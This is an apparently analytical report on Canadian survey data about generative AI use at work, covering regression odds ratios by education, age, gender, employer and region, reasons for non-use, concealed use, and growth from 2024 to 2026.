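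Differences within occupations may also explain why 14.2% of workers in low-exposure jobs used generative AI. A self-employed carpenter, for example, has to write quotes, chase late payments and answer complaints. The index treats carpentry as manual work, but a carpenter who used generative AI to write even one invoice would count as a user in the survey.

The weak link between complementarity and use is harder to interpret than retail's low figure. Complementarity is meant to indicate whether AI will assist or replace people, and heavy use is consistent with either. A programmer may use a coding assistant all day because it does so much of the job, which is also why an employer might eventually need fewer programmers. A high score also doesn't protect everyone in an occupation. Pizzinelli and colleagues point out that workers who lack the skills to use AI could lose out even where demand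 for the occupation grows. Testing the index would require data on jobs and pay. If it is right, employment and wages should eventually do better in high-complementarity occupations than in equally exposed occupations with low complementarity. In early evidence from Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew at all levels of exposure.

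## Do education, age, gender and employer size matter once the job is taken into account?

In 2024–25, 37.0% of Canadian workers with a bachelor's degree or higher used generative AI at work, compared with 7.4% of those with a high school diploma or less. People with degrees also tend to have jobs where use is most common, so we can't tell from these figures whether education itself matters. Comparisons by age, gender, employer and region have the same problem. In Statistics Canada's June 2026 study of the CSWC, Tara Hahmann and Marton Lovei tried to account for workers' jobs. Among workers in similar jobs, they still found large differences by education and between workers over and under 55. The difference between men and women was small, and employer size hardly mattered.

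### How the regression works

Hahmann and Lovei used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to analyze whether people had used generative AI at work in the past year. They included eight characteristics: industry, occupation, the skill level an occupation usually requires, type and size of employer, education, age, gender and region. The method estimates how the odds of use vary with each characteristic among people who are alike in the other seven.

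The equation has this form:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that a person used generative AI, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds. Each *x* is 1 if the person has a characteristic, such as a graduate degree, and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the values of *b* that best fit the survey answers. The odds ratio, *e* to the power of *b*, is the odds for people with the characteristic divided by the odds for a reference group that is otherwise the same.

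The odds ratio for a graduate degree is 3.07, with high school or less as the reference group. If 10% of workers with high school or less in some kind of job used generative AI, their odds of using it would be 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 3.07 gives odds of 0.341 for workers with a graduate degree. That means about 25% of them would use it (0.341 ÷ 1.341), which is 2.5 times the share for the reference group. If the starting point were 50%, the same odds ratio would give 75%, which is only 1.5 times as high.

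An odds ratio of 3 means roughly "three times as likely" only where very few people use the tools. The Business Council of Alberta's *Canadians are increasingly using AI on the job* (2026) describes the result for graduate degrees this way.

The highest odds ratio in the regression is 4.31, for management and professional occupations compared with those that usually require high school or less. If a worker in the second group has a 10% chance of using generative AI, an otherwise similar worker in a professional job has a 32% chance. Odds ratios for different characteristics multiply, so adding a graduate degree raises the chance to 60%.

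### Education

Before controls, degree holders' odds of using generative AI were 7.3 times those of workers with high school or less. With controls, the odds ratio fell to 2.20 for workers with a bachelor's degree and 3.07 for those with a graduate degree. For workers with college or other qualifications below a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.3 to 1.57.

Multiplying the high school group's 7.4% rate of generative AI use by the two degree ratios gives 15% and 20%, well short of graduates' actual 37.0%. By this rough calculation, between a quarter and two fifths of the 30-point gap remains after adjustment, and the rest comes from graduates' jobs and other characteristics. The rest still matters, since many people get professional jobs through their degrees. The raw figures are therefore the right ones for describing which Canadians use AI at work, though the adjusted ones are better for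 predicting whether two people in similar jobs will differ.

One possible reason for the difference by education is that the regression groups together people who do different work. It uses only ten occupational groups, and software developers, engineers and architects are all in the same one. If people with graduate degrees do more of the writing and analysis within a group, the odds ratio for education will partly reflect their tasks. Hahmann and Lovei got the same main findings when they reran the regression with both finer and broader groups of occupations and industries. This makes the explanation less likely, but people with the same job title can still do different work.

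*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. It compared employees within the same occupation, using a finer classification than the Canadian one, and adjusted for how much problem-solving and other abstract work each person reported. Education still mattered, especially in occupations where AI could help with more of the work. For each standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to AI, use rose by 2.7 percentage points more among workers with post-secondary education than among other workers.

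Henseke suggests that education makes it easier to learn the tools, because users have to write good requests, judge the results and fit them into their work. The data are consistent with this but do not test it. Educated people may also have more colleagues who use AI, or the curiosity that led them to university may have led them to try a chatbot. Neither the Canadian nor the European study can show that getting a degree would lead a person to start using generative AI.

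### Age

The table shows the results by age. The odds ratios before controls are calculated from the rounded shares of users.

| Age | Used generative AI, 2024–25 | Odds ratio before controls | Odds ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 24 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 to 54 | 27% | 3.3 | 1.22 |
| 55 to 69 | 15% | 1.6 | 0.61 |

Most of the gap between young and core-aged workers disappears once the controls are added. Hahmann and Lovei say the rate among young people is low mainly because they are concentrated in occupations where use is rare and skill requirements are low. The remaining ratio of 1.22 is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 1.57, so a moderate gap is still possible.

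Workers aged 55 to 69 used generative AI more than those under 25, but less than young people with similar jobs and education. Their odds of using it were about half those of core-aged workers, both before controls (odds ratio 0.48) and after (0.50). Differences in jobs and education therefore explain almost none of the gap between older and core-aged workers.

Older workers' lower use could be due to age itself, as people close to retirement have less time to benefit from learning a new tool. It could also be due to generation, and the gap would then shrink as today's 50-year-olds grow older. One year of data is not enough to tell which. Henseke cites surveys of workers in several countries that also found lower use at older ages, and notes that computers and the internet spread in the same way.

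The July 2026 release appears to contradict the finding for young people. In jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, a group that includes doctors, teachers and engineers, 56.9% of workers aged 25 to 54 used generative AI, compared with 39.1% of those aged 15 to 24, according to Canadian HR Reporter. That is an odds ratio of 2.06, well above the top of the confidence interval in the June study.

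The main reason is probably that the July comparison controls for much less. It compares workers in the same exposure group, but their occupations, industries and education can differ widely. The group includes most managers, for example, and few people under 25 are managers. If the 75.1% rate of use that Roach reports covers managers of every kind, they make up about a third of the group, and the rate for everyone else in it must be about 43%. A young workforce with no managers would then be 11 points below the group's average of 53.8% even if age made no difference. The actual rate for young workers is 39.1%, only 4 points below that 43%.

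Other differences between the surveys may also contribute:

- The June study gives a single odds ratio for age across all jobs. Young people could lag in professional jobs but not in shops and restaurants, where many of them work.
- The June data are from September 2024 to July 2025. Core-aged workers may have pulled ahead since then.
- Proxy answers in the March 2026 survey may have lowered the figure for young people in particular, if parents answered for them.

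Statistics Canada could settle the question by running the June regression on the March data, with a separate estimate for age in each exposure group.

### Gender

In 2024–25, 22% of men and 22% of women used generative AI at work. With controls, however, the odds ratio for men relative to women is 1.15. If 22% of women used it, 24.5% of otherwise similar men would, a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. The confidence interval, from 1.02 to 1.29, only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

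Men and women can use generative AI at the same overall rate but at different rates within the same kind of work, if more men than women work where hardly anyone uses it. The table uses Hahmann and Lovei's rates for men and women in two industries. For trades, transport and equipment operators, it applies their overall rate to both sexes. The numbers of workers are invented.

| Type of work | Women | Rate | Users | Men | Rate | Users |
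|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 500 | 13% | 65 | 100 | 21% | 21 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 300 | 47% | 141 | 300 | 55% | 165 |
| Trades, transport and equipment operation | 200 | 5% | 10 | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 21.6% | 216 | 1,000 | 21.6% | 216 |

Men are 8 points ahead in both industries, but 600 of the 1,000 men do work where the rate is only 5%, which lowers their overall rate to that of the women.

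The gaps within the two industries are also larger than the regression result. They are equivalent to odds ratios of about 1.8 in health care and 1.4 in professional services, compared with 1.15 after controls. Men and women in the same industry often do different jobs, and Hahmann and Lovei warn that their broad occupational groups miss some of the differences in tasks. Better controls could therefore reduce the 1.15 further, or increase it if women's tasks are better suited to AI.

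The same caution applies to the largest gap in the July release. In jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, men's rate of use was 11.7 percentage points higher than women's. If the group were half men and half women, about 52% of the men and 40% of the women would have used the tools. But the group includes both software development, where most workers are men, and office support, where most are women. In the CSWC, 48.7% of workers in natural and applied sciences used generative AI, compared with 30.2% in business, finance and administration. If the share of men in technical jobs were 20 points higher than the share of women, and the share in office jobs 20 points lower, those rates would produce a gap of 3.7 points even if men and women in the same job used the tools equally. Differences in jobs probably explain part of the 11.7 points, but men and women would have to be distributed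 very unequally across jobs to explain all of it.

Canadian HR Reporter also reports that the gender gap almost vanished in low-exposure jobs. Henseke found a similar pattern in Europe, where 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI at work in 2024. Among the fifth of workers in the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation. Among the least exposed fifth, men and women did not differ significantly, but only 1.5% of those workers used AI, so any gap had to be small.

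Henseke also tested how much of the European gender gap other characteristics could explain, and almost all of it remained unexplained. Among people of the same age group and country, the gap was 4.3 points. It widened to 5.6 points after controls for education and seniority, because women's qualifications should have made them more likely to use AI. Adding controls for occupation, computer use and job content narrowed it to 4.4 points, and adding industry, hours and workplace size narrowed it to 4.0.

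#### Why might the gap arise?

Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations. According to Henseke, they found that the share of women who had used the tools at work was 16 percentage points lower than the share of men. The gap remained among coworkers with the same mix of tasks. Women were more likely to say that they needed training or were unsure how useful the tools would be. Among those who did not use the tools, men were more likely to cite their employer's restrictions. If the same is true in Canada, training would help women more than men, while men would benefit more from looser workplace rules.

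*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) argues that skills and confidence explain only part of the gender gap in AI use, because people also consider what AI may do to society. In a UK government survey with 9,172 responses from 2023 and 2024, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health or the environment, and it exceeded 45 percentage points among younger, digitally skilled people with strong concerns.

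Concern about AI seems to go with lower use mostly among women, while many worried men use the tools anyway. The researchers trained statistical models to predict who used generative AI, separately for men and women. Perceived risk to society was among the strongest predictors for women but was less useful for predicting men's use. The researchers also matched similar respondents from the two years and found that greater optimism about AI went with a larger increase in use among women.

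Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's caution may be a reasonable response to real harms, in which case training alone would not close the gap. But their evidence on cause is weaker than that from the Danish comparison of coworkers. The two survey waves covered different people, so they could not observe anyone becoming more optimistic and then starting to use AI. People may also worry less because they have used the tools and found them harmless.

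The UK results on personal use may not carry over to work either. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, found that women used chatbots less often and for fewer activities than men, but that women's use was mostly for work or study. The gap between men and women may therefore be smaller at work than at home. The study also cites education research that found women were more likely to avoid generative AI for fear that others would think they were cheating. Employees might worry that their managers would think the same, particularly if the employer has no clear policy.

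Another possibility is that women are adopting the tools later. Henseke notes that newer research by Bick and co-authors found much smaller gender differences across several countries by late 2025. Canada's 11.7-point gap in March 2026 suggests that the difference has not disappeared everywhere, but that figure lacks the controls needed to compare it with the earlier ratio of 1.15.

### Employers

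Workers in private firms with fewer than 20 employees used generative AI least in 2024–25. The table compares other workers with this reference group.

| Type of worker | Used generative AI, 2024–25 | Odds ratio before controls | Odds ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector, fewer than 20 employees | 15.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Private sector, 20 to 99 | 17.4% | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Private sector, 100 to 500 | 24.1% | 1.8 | 1.28 |
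| Private sector, over 500 | 23.3% | 1.7 | 1.11 |
| Public sector | 25.4% | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Self-employed | 25.5% | 1.9 | 1.13 |

After controls, only the ratio for firms with 100 to 500 employees is still statistically significant, and its confidence interval starts at 1.01. With five comparisons, one could well be significant by chance. The ratios do not rise steadily with size, since the largest firms have almost the same ratio as those with 20 to 99 employees. The controls change the public sector's result most. Its high rate of use seems to come from its many teachers and other professionals, because public employees were no more likely to use AI than similar workers in small private firms.

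Employer size matters little for a measure that counts even a single use in a year, perhaps because a worker in a five-person firm can open the same free chatbot as one at a bank. A difference was reasonable to expect, since Hahmann and Lovei point out that large firms can afford more technical support, while self-employed people have fewer rules to follow. Size could still greatly affect how intensively people use AI or whether they have a paid tool connected to the company's files.

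How an employer treats its staff may matter more than its size. In the European data, Henseke found that exposed employees were more likely to use AI if they had a say in decisions at work, such as setting objectives or improving how the work was done. This link held after controlling for education and tasks, but the link with working in a place with more than 100 people did not. Managers who consult their staff may be more willing to let them experiment, but workers who like trying new things may also seek out such workplaces.

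### Regions

British Columbia had the highest rate of use at 25.0%, followed by Ontario at 23.6%, Quebec at 21.2% and Alberta at 21.1%. Rates were lowest in the Atlantic provinces (17.5%) and in Manitoba and Saskatchewan (16.8%). With controls for factors such as job and education, only British Columbia differs significantly from Ontario. The odds ratios for the other regions range from 0.91 in the Atlantic provinces to 1.09 in Alberta, so workers with similar jobs and education were about equally likely to use generative AI in most of the country.

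Every region's odds of AI use rise relative to Ontario's once Hahmann and Lovei add the controls, which suggests that Ontario has the mix of jobs and workers most favourable to AI use. British Columbia's lead therefore grows, from 1.08 times Ontario's odds before the controls to 1.25 times after. Starting from Ontario's rate of 23.6%, an odds ratio of 1.25 gives a rate of 27.9%, which is about 4 percentage points higher, or 18% more likely. The Business Council of Alberta misread the ratio as 25% more likely. The study does not explain why British Columbia's rate is higher. The province may have more technology firms within the broad industry categories, or its workers may have started using AI earlier for reasons the survey did not cover.

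## Why did nearly two-thirds of workers not use it?

More than half of the Canadian workers who did not use generative AI said it did not apply to their work. The table shows the three most common reasons, according to Canadian HR Reporter. Multiplying each percentage by 0.641, the share of workers who did not use the tools, gives the share of all workers who gave that reason.

| Reason for not using generative AI | Share of non-users | Share of all workers | People |
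|---|---|---|---|
| No applicability to the work | 56.0% | 35.9% | 7.5 million |
| No interest | 21.6% | 13.8% | 2.9 million |
| Security, privacy, environmental or ethical concerns | 9.8% | 6.3% | 1.3 million |

The workers who see no application for the tools in their job are therefore as numerous as those who used them.

Liang also mentions lack of skills and knowledge, followed by organizational policies, but gives no percentages for either. If Liang's list runs from most to least common, each applied to fewer than 9.8% of non-users. A low figure for skills would fit US results from Pew Research Center (2025). Among workers who did not use AI chatbots, 36% said a major reason was having no use for them in their job, 22% cited lack of interest, and 10% cited not knowing how to use them.

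The ranking depends partly on how Statistics Canada worded the question. Six of the 11 possible answers concern access, skills and support:

- lack of access to the tools
- difficulty fitting them into existing work
- lack of skills or knowledge
- lack of structured training from the employer
- no time during work hours for informal training
- few incentives or rewards

Workers whose employers have never offered any help could choose any of these reasons, while those who see no use for the tools have only one to choose, so each of these reasons may have a small share even if the problem is common. Respondents could probably give more than one reason, since the question refers to "reasons" in the plural. If each gave only one, the eight reasons missing from the table would together account for 12.6% of non-users, or 8.1% of all workers.

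### How familiar are workers with possible uses?

Among workers who had heard of generative AI tools, 51.5% were familiar with ways to apply them to their work. MobileSyrup breaks down the answers for this group.

| Answer | Share of those aware of the tools | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Very familiar | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Somewhat or moderately familiar | 36.5% | 34.1% |
| Not familiar at all | 11.1% | 10.4% |
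| Familiar with the tools, but they have no applicability | 37.4% | 34.9% |
| Had never heard of the tools | – | 6.6% |

About 48% of all workers had at least some idea of how they could use generative AI in their work, but only 35.9% had used it. Even if every user belonged to that 48%, another 12% of workers, or about 2.6 million people, had an idea but had not used it at work within the year, and they make up at least 19% of non-users. Teaching these workers what the tools can do would probably change little, because they already have some idea.

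The share who saw no application (34.9%) is close to the share who gave this as their reason for not using the tools (35.9%). But the two results are not independent, because respondents had already seen the phrase "no applicability to your work" before the question on reasons, and some may have repeated their earlier answer. The earlier answer also combines two claims, that the person knows the tools and that the tools are no help in the job. Someone who has barely tried a chatbot but doubts it would help must choose between this answer and "not familiar at all".

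### What does "not applicable" mean?

A line cook who says generative AI doesn't apply to the job is probably right, if the manager writes the menus and schedules. A warehouse supervisor who writes a safety notice every week might give the same answer only because he has never thought of having a chatbot draft it. The survey counts both answers as "no applicability".

The mix of jobs in Canada suggests that many of these answers are like the cook's. About 40% of employees have low-exposure jobs, and only 14.2% of workers in those jobs used the tools. Non-users in low-exposure jobs therefore make up roughly 34% of all workers. If they had all answered "no applicability", they would account for nearly all of the 35.9% who gave that answer.

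Some non-users in less exposed jobs must have given other reasons, however. If 80% of the group chose "no applicability", they would account for 27.5 of the 35.9 points. The other 8.4 points would come from exposed jobs and represent more than a quarter of the non-users there. If only 60% chose it, so did about half of the non-users in exposed jobs. Some of those people, such as shop assistants, may be right that the tools are little help. Others probably do desk work much like that of colleagues who use the tools. Statistics Canada could narrow the range by publishing the reasons separately for each exposure group.

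Generative AI has some uses even in low-exposure jobs, where 14.2% of workers used it. Many of the other 86% may have no paperwork to do, so they haven't necessarily overlooked a use for it.

Canadian HR Reporter notes, without giving figures, that non-users in the private sector were more likely than those in the public sector to say the tools were not applicable. We would expect this if the answer mostly reflects the job, because private companies employ most of Canada's cooks, truck drivers and shop assistants, while many public employees are teachers or other professionals. But rules about confidential data, for example, may also give public employees more reason to choose another answer.

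There is some evidence that workers overlook possible uses. Techtalent.ca reported on a survey of entry-level workers in which about a third did not use AI. They hesitated mainly because they lacked training and were unsure how AI applied to their role. Businesses can have the same difficulty. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) lists lack of knowledge of AI's capabilities among the reasons for not planning to use it.

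Roach expects that non-users' views could change quickly. Statistics Canada offered the same list of reasons in September 2026, and the results can partly test this. Few jobs change much in six months, so a large drop in "no applicability" would mean either that the March answers were mistaken, because workers had overlooked uses they later found, or that the tools had since become useful for more kinds of work.

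### Would training and employer support raise use?

If many non-users have not seen a use for the tools, training should turn some of them into users. Surveys in Canada show that workers want more training, but do not show how much difference training makes.

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,501 Canadian adults for the bank TD in February 2026. Only 37% reported adequate training from their employer on using AI at work, according to Ipsos' *Canadians Acknowledge Overstating AI Skills at Work as Expectations Grow* (2026). Employment Hero, a company that sells human resources software, surveyed 1,500 Canadian workers in April and May. Of these workers, 51% said their employer did little or nothing to help them build AI skills, and 58% had learned their AI skills from social media, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Nearly half of Canadian workers feel guilty using AI at work*.

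Many employers also leave the rules unclear. *Skills Gaps Persist in Canada as AI Tech Adoption Outpaces Training* (Thomas, 2026) covers a Harris Poll survey of Canadian job seekers and hiring managers for the recruitment firm Express Employment Professionals. Only 29% of companies provided a list of approved or preferred AI tools, while 79% of job seekers expected formal training. Without such a list, cautious employees may avoid the tools, while others may use personal accounts. Express and Employment Hero both sell services to employers, so they have a commercial interest in publicizing gaps that employers might pay to fill.

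AI use can grow without more training. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) summarises a 2026 report by the consulting firm PwC, which surveyed 49,364 workers in 48 countries and regions. The share using AI at work rose by 10 percentage points in a year to 64%, while the share with access to the learning resources they needed fell from 59% to 51%. These figures cover the whole sample, so they do not show whether workers who received training were more likely to start using AI. The question about resources also covered training and development in general, not just for AI.

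The Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which represents small and medium-sized firms, found that businesses investing in AI were 5.4 percentage points more likely to invest in employee training. But the training may not have caused the adoption, because a firm may buy AI tools first and then train its staff to use them.

None of this evidence can show how many of the 35.9% would use the tools with better support, but a trial could. An employer would offer training to a random half of the staff who say generative AI doesn't apply to their work, then compare the two halves several months later. The trial would need to measure regular use, because almost anyone will try a chatbot once during a course.

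### How much use do workers hide?

Some people who told Statistics Canada they had not used generative AI may have used it. In the Employment Hero survey, 43% of Canadian workers felt guilty about using AI to produce work, 39% felt it was like cheating to use it for parts of their job, and 34% actively hid their use from their employer. In the same survey, 45% of the business leaders suspected that employees were using personal AI accounts without the company's knowledge.

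The 34% cannot be directly combined with the official figure. If 34% of all Canadian workers hid their use of generative AI and only 35.9% used it, nearly 95% of users would be hiding it. Employment Hero's sample probably had a much higher share of users than the workforce as a whole, or its respondents counted more tools as AI.

Unofficial use is common. Melbourne Business School's global study, *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, compared with 42% who used tools from their employer. In Statistics Canada's June study, Hahmann and Lovei suggest that workers may be adopting generative AI on their own initiative, alongside or outside their employer's formal plans. But workers who use free tools aren't necessarily hiding it, and many managers know and don't mind.

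Workers who hide their AI use from an employer may still report it to Statistics Canada, which does not pass individual answers to employers. But concealment could lower the official figure. Some workers may not admit to using AI because they feel it is cheating or do not trust the promise of confidentiality. Others may not have told their household either, so a household member answering for them would mistakenly report no use.

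The true share of AI users is the reported share divided by the fraction of users the survey records correctly. If 10% of users were recorded as non-users, the reported 35.9% would mean a true share of 39.9%. If 34% were, the true share would be 54.4%, though this assumes that everyone who hides AI use from an employer also hides it from the survey.

Exaggeration, unlike concealment, raises the reported share. In the TD survey, 32% of respondents admitted overstating their AI skills to colleagues. If a fraction *f* of non-users claim to have used the tools, the reported share becomes *u* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *u*) × *f*. With *h* at 10% and *f* at 5%, the true share is 36.4%, almost the same as the official figure. A lower rate of exaggeration can offset a higher rate of concealment because non-users outnumber users.

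Statistics Canada could look for concealment in data it already has by comparing people who answered for themselves with similar people for whom someone else in the household answered. A lower rate of use in the second group would indicate that household members didn't know about some of the use, whether or not anyone was hiding it. Statistics Canada could also look for people in desk jobs who use generative AI daily outside work but report never using it on the job. Some will have an employer that forbids it, but a large number would suggest concealment.

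A list experiment could estimate how many workers use generative AI, including those unwilling to admit it. Researchers show half the respondents four ordinary work habits, such as eating lunch at a desk, and ask only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "used generative AI for work". If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 40% of people have used generative AI for work, though no individual had to say so. The method needs a large sample because the ordinary habits add a lot of random variation. With 20,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. An employer could also compare anonymous survey answers with its network records, but those wouldn't show use on personal phones.

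### Refusal and lack of interest

Some workers who avoid generative AI have the training and confidence to use it. Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of McGill University's management faculty, told Canadian HR Reporter that some employees actively resist it. For example, an accountant who refuses to paste a client's tax return into a free chatbot may understand the tool well.

Official guidance covers many of the same concerns. In a guide for federal institutions, the Government of Canada (2024) warns that generative AI can produce inaccurate content, amplify biases, and violate privacy and intellectual property laws. It can also affect public servants' skill and judgement and harm the environment, according to the guide. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada states that organisations using generative AI must comply with existing privacy law, so an employee who carelessly enters personal information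 into a tool could put their employer in breach of that law.

Unions have raised similar objections. In a brief to the Senate, the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE, 2026) called for a ban on repurposing data or selling it to third parties, and for assessments of AI's effects on the environment and human rights. CUPE (2025) earlier warned that workplace AI can intensify work and erode workers' privacy. That warning applies most directly to systems that employers use to manage or monitor staff, which workers can't avoid by refusing to use a chatbot.

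An employer can address some privacy objections by providing a tool that keeps company data confidential. This would not satisfy someone who objects to the electricity and water that data centres use, or to how developers obtained their training data. People often decline to take part in something they think is wrong, even when, as here, one person's refusal has almost no effect on it.

The 9.8% probably does not include everyone with such objections. The published answer option mentions "security, privacy or ethical concerns" but not the environment, so some people with environmental concerns may have chosen "other" or "no interest". Others object to the technology but use it anyway. Canadian HR Reporter reported that in a survey by the software and consulting company Adaptavist, 36% of workers said they would remove generative AI from the world if they could.

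Lack of interest can also be a reasonable judgement that the tools aren't worth the trouble. In a survey from the research network Obvia (2026), 44% of unionized Quebec workers who regularly used AI reported productivity gains, while 26% reported a loss of efficiency. Workers have little reason to start using a chatbot if they see colleagues spend longer correcting its drafts than they would have spent writing them.

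## How fast is use at work growing?

The share of Canadian workers who had used generative AI at work in the past year rose by about one percentage point a month from late 2024 to March 2026. Statistics Canada measured this share in four waves of the CSWC and then in the LFS. The last column of the table shows what each result would have been if use had risen in a straight line from the first survey to the last.

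| Survey | Collection dates | Used generative AI | 95% confidence interval | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSWC | 23 September to 18 October 2024 | 16.6% | 15.3–18.0% | 16.6% |
| CSWC | 16 December 2024 to 17 January 2025 | 20.1% | 18.5–21.6% | 19.7% |
| CSWC | 17 March to 17 April 2025 | 22.6% | 21.1–24.1% | 23.0% |
| CSWC | 23 June to 18 July 2025 | 29.5% | 27.5–31.2% | 26.4% |
| LFS | March 2026 | 35.9% | about 35–37% (estimate) | 35.9% |

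Use rose by 12.9 percentage points in the nine months between the first and fourth CSWC waves, or 1.4 points a month. It rose by another 6.4 points in the roughly eight and a half months to March 2026, or about 0.75 points a month. On these figures, growth slowed by nearly half.

### Did growth really slow?

The apparent slowdown depends heavily on the fourth wave, whose result is three points above the straight line, while the second and third are within half a point of it. In June 2026, Statistics Canada cited the seven-point jump between the third and fourth waves as a sign of "potentially accelerating uptake". Once the March 2026 figure is added, the same high result makes growth appear to slow afterwards.

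If the true share in the summer of 2025 was 27.5%, the bottom of the confidence interval, use grew by 1.2 percentage points a month before the fourth wave and 1.0 after it. Sampling error in that wave could therefore account for about two thirds of the slowdown. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because steady growth would have put the share at 26.4%, which is outside the interval.

Leaving out the fourth wave removes the slowdown. Use grew by 1.0 point a month between the first and third waves, and by 1.1 points a month from the third wave to March 2026.

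Having fewer people left who could start using the tools does not explain why growth dropped after July 2025, although it must slow growth eventually. The increase up to the fourth wave equalled 15% of the workers who had not been using generative AI at the start, while the increase from then until March 2026 equalled only 9% of the remaining non-users.

### Are the two surveys comparable?

Statistics Canada has not presented the five figures as one series. Its weekly summary of the July release gives the 35.9% without comparing it with the CSWC. The first CSWC release, *Canadian Survey on Working Conditions, 2024-2025* (2026), describes the CSWC as a new survey that complements the LFS and its supplements. The table compares the two surveys' designs.

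| | CSWC | LFS supplement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Employed people aged 15 to 69 in the provinces | The same, with minor differences |
| Sample | About 37,000 people contacted, after their six months in the LFS | Roughly 43,000 households, in their second to fifth month in the LFS |
| Method | Online or by telephone, voluntary | Online or by telephone, voluntary |
| Who answers | The selected person | One member of the household for everyone |
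| Position of the question on AI use | 49th | 6th |
| Examples of generative AI tools | Named products | None |

The two surveys' populations differ too little to matter much. The CSWC excludes unpaid family workers, whom the LFS counts as employed, but Canada has very few of them. The CSWC's first wave also covered people who were working in mid-August 2024, so it missed anyone who found a job between then and the interview.

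The method of collection is also an unlikely explanation. Statistics Canada offered CSWC respondents an online questionnaire or a telephone interview, and its *Labour Market Indicators (LMI)* describes the same choice for the 2025 LFS supplement. People who have finished six months of LFS interviews may be unusually willing to answer surveys, but it is unclear whether they use AI more or less than others.

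Proxy answers in the LFS are a more serious concern. The CSWC probably has few of them, because it asks about personal matters such as harassment and whether respondents feel they do useful work. If use had kept growing by 1.4 points a month, it would have reached about 42% in March 2026. The LFS would have had to miss one user in seven to show 35.9% instead. If half of the answers came from proxies, as in the regular LFS, the proxies would have had to overlook nearly three users in ten. That seems high, but if they overlooked half that share, use still grew by about 1.1 points a month.

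The question's position in the survey could have the opposite effect. CSWC respondents reached it after as many as 48 others, and some may have chosen "none of the above" to finish sooner. In that case, the CSWC figures are too low, and the increase to March 2026 is smaller than it looks.

The examples in the question may also have affected the growth measured by the CSWC. The questionnaire for the first wave, Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Working Conditions 2024-2025*, lists ChatGPT, Google Bard (already renamed Gemini) and the image generator DALL-E. The June 2026 study lists Microsoft Copilot and Gemini instead of Bard and DALL-E. If the agency updated the examples between waves, people who knew Copilot from their office software may have become more likely to answer yes, even if their use had not changed.

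These differences make it hard to say whether growth slowed, but they are unlikely to explain most of the increase since 2024. In the CSWC alone, use rose 12.9 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

### How the 12-month window affects the trend

Because of the 12-month window, the survey results can keep rising for a while after current use has levelled off. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 workers use the tools in a given month. Every month after that, ten people try them for the first time and ten others give them up, so the number of current users stays at 200. But those who stopped still count as past-year users, so the survey result rises by one point a month, from 20% to 32% over the next year. It then levels off, because people who stopped more than a year ago drop out of the count.

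That is about the pace of growth in Canada, so some of the increase could be people who tried the tools and stopped, though neither survey can show how many.

The 12-month window also delays any fall in the figure, although it counts new users immediately. If every worker in Canada had stopped using generative AI on 1 April 2026, a survey that day would still have found about 36%. A survey in September would have counted everyone who had used the tools between September 2025 and March 2026, probably most of the same people. The figure would not have reached zero until April 2027.

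Surveys less than a year apart cover some of the same months, so someone who used a chatbot at work only in May 2025 counts as a user in both the fourth wave and the March 2026 survey. The periods covered by the third wave and the March 2026 survey barely overlap, so they are the best pair for measuring a year's growth. Between them, use rose by 13.3 percentage points, from 22.6% to 35.9%.

The LFS measures how often people currently use the tools, but one survey cannot show whether current use is growing too. In the United States, Gallup has asked repeatedly about AI use at work. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 30% of workers used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% used it daily, and describes a steady increase since the first quarter. People who tried AI once and stopped cannot explain a rise in daily use. Canada may well follow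 the same pattern, though its workers could also be trying the tools without going on to use them regularly.

### Where did the growth come from?

The June study gives industry figures only as averages over the four CSWC waves, which centre on about February 2025. The table compares them with the results for March 2026, about 13 months later. The last column divides each industry's increase by the share of its workers who had not been using the tools, to show how much of its possible growth the industry achieved.

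| Industry | CSWC average, 2024–25 | March 2026 | Increase in points | Ratio | Increase as a share of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food services | 5% | 16.3% | 11.3 | 3.3 | 12% |
| Agriculture | 6% | 17.5% | 11.5 | 2.9 | 12% |
| Finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing | 38% | 59.2% | 21.2 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 52% | 65.6% | 13.6 | 1.3 | 28% |
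| Educational services | 42% | 53.0% | 11.0 | 1.3 | 19% |
| All industries | 22.1% | 35.9% | 13.8 | 1.6 | 18% |

Use grew fastest by ratio in accommodation and food services, and fastest in percentage points in finance. The two measures give different answers because a ratio depends on the starting level. An increase of 11.3 points more than triples a rate of 5% but raises a rate of 52% by only about a fifth. Use in professional services could not double, because it would exceed 100%. The increase in points better indicates how many people started using the tools, while the ratio shows how quickly use spread from a low base.

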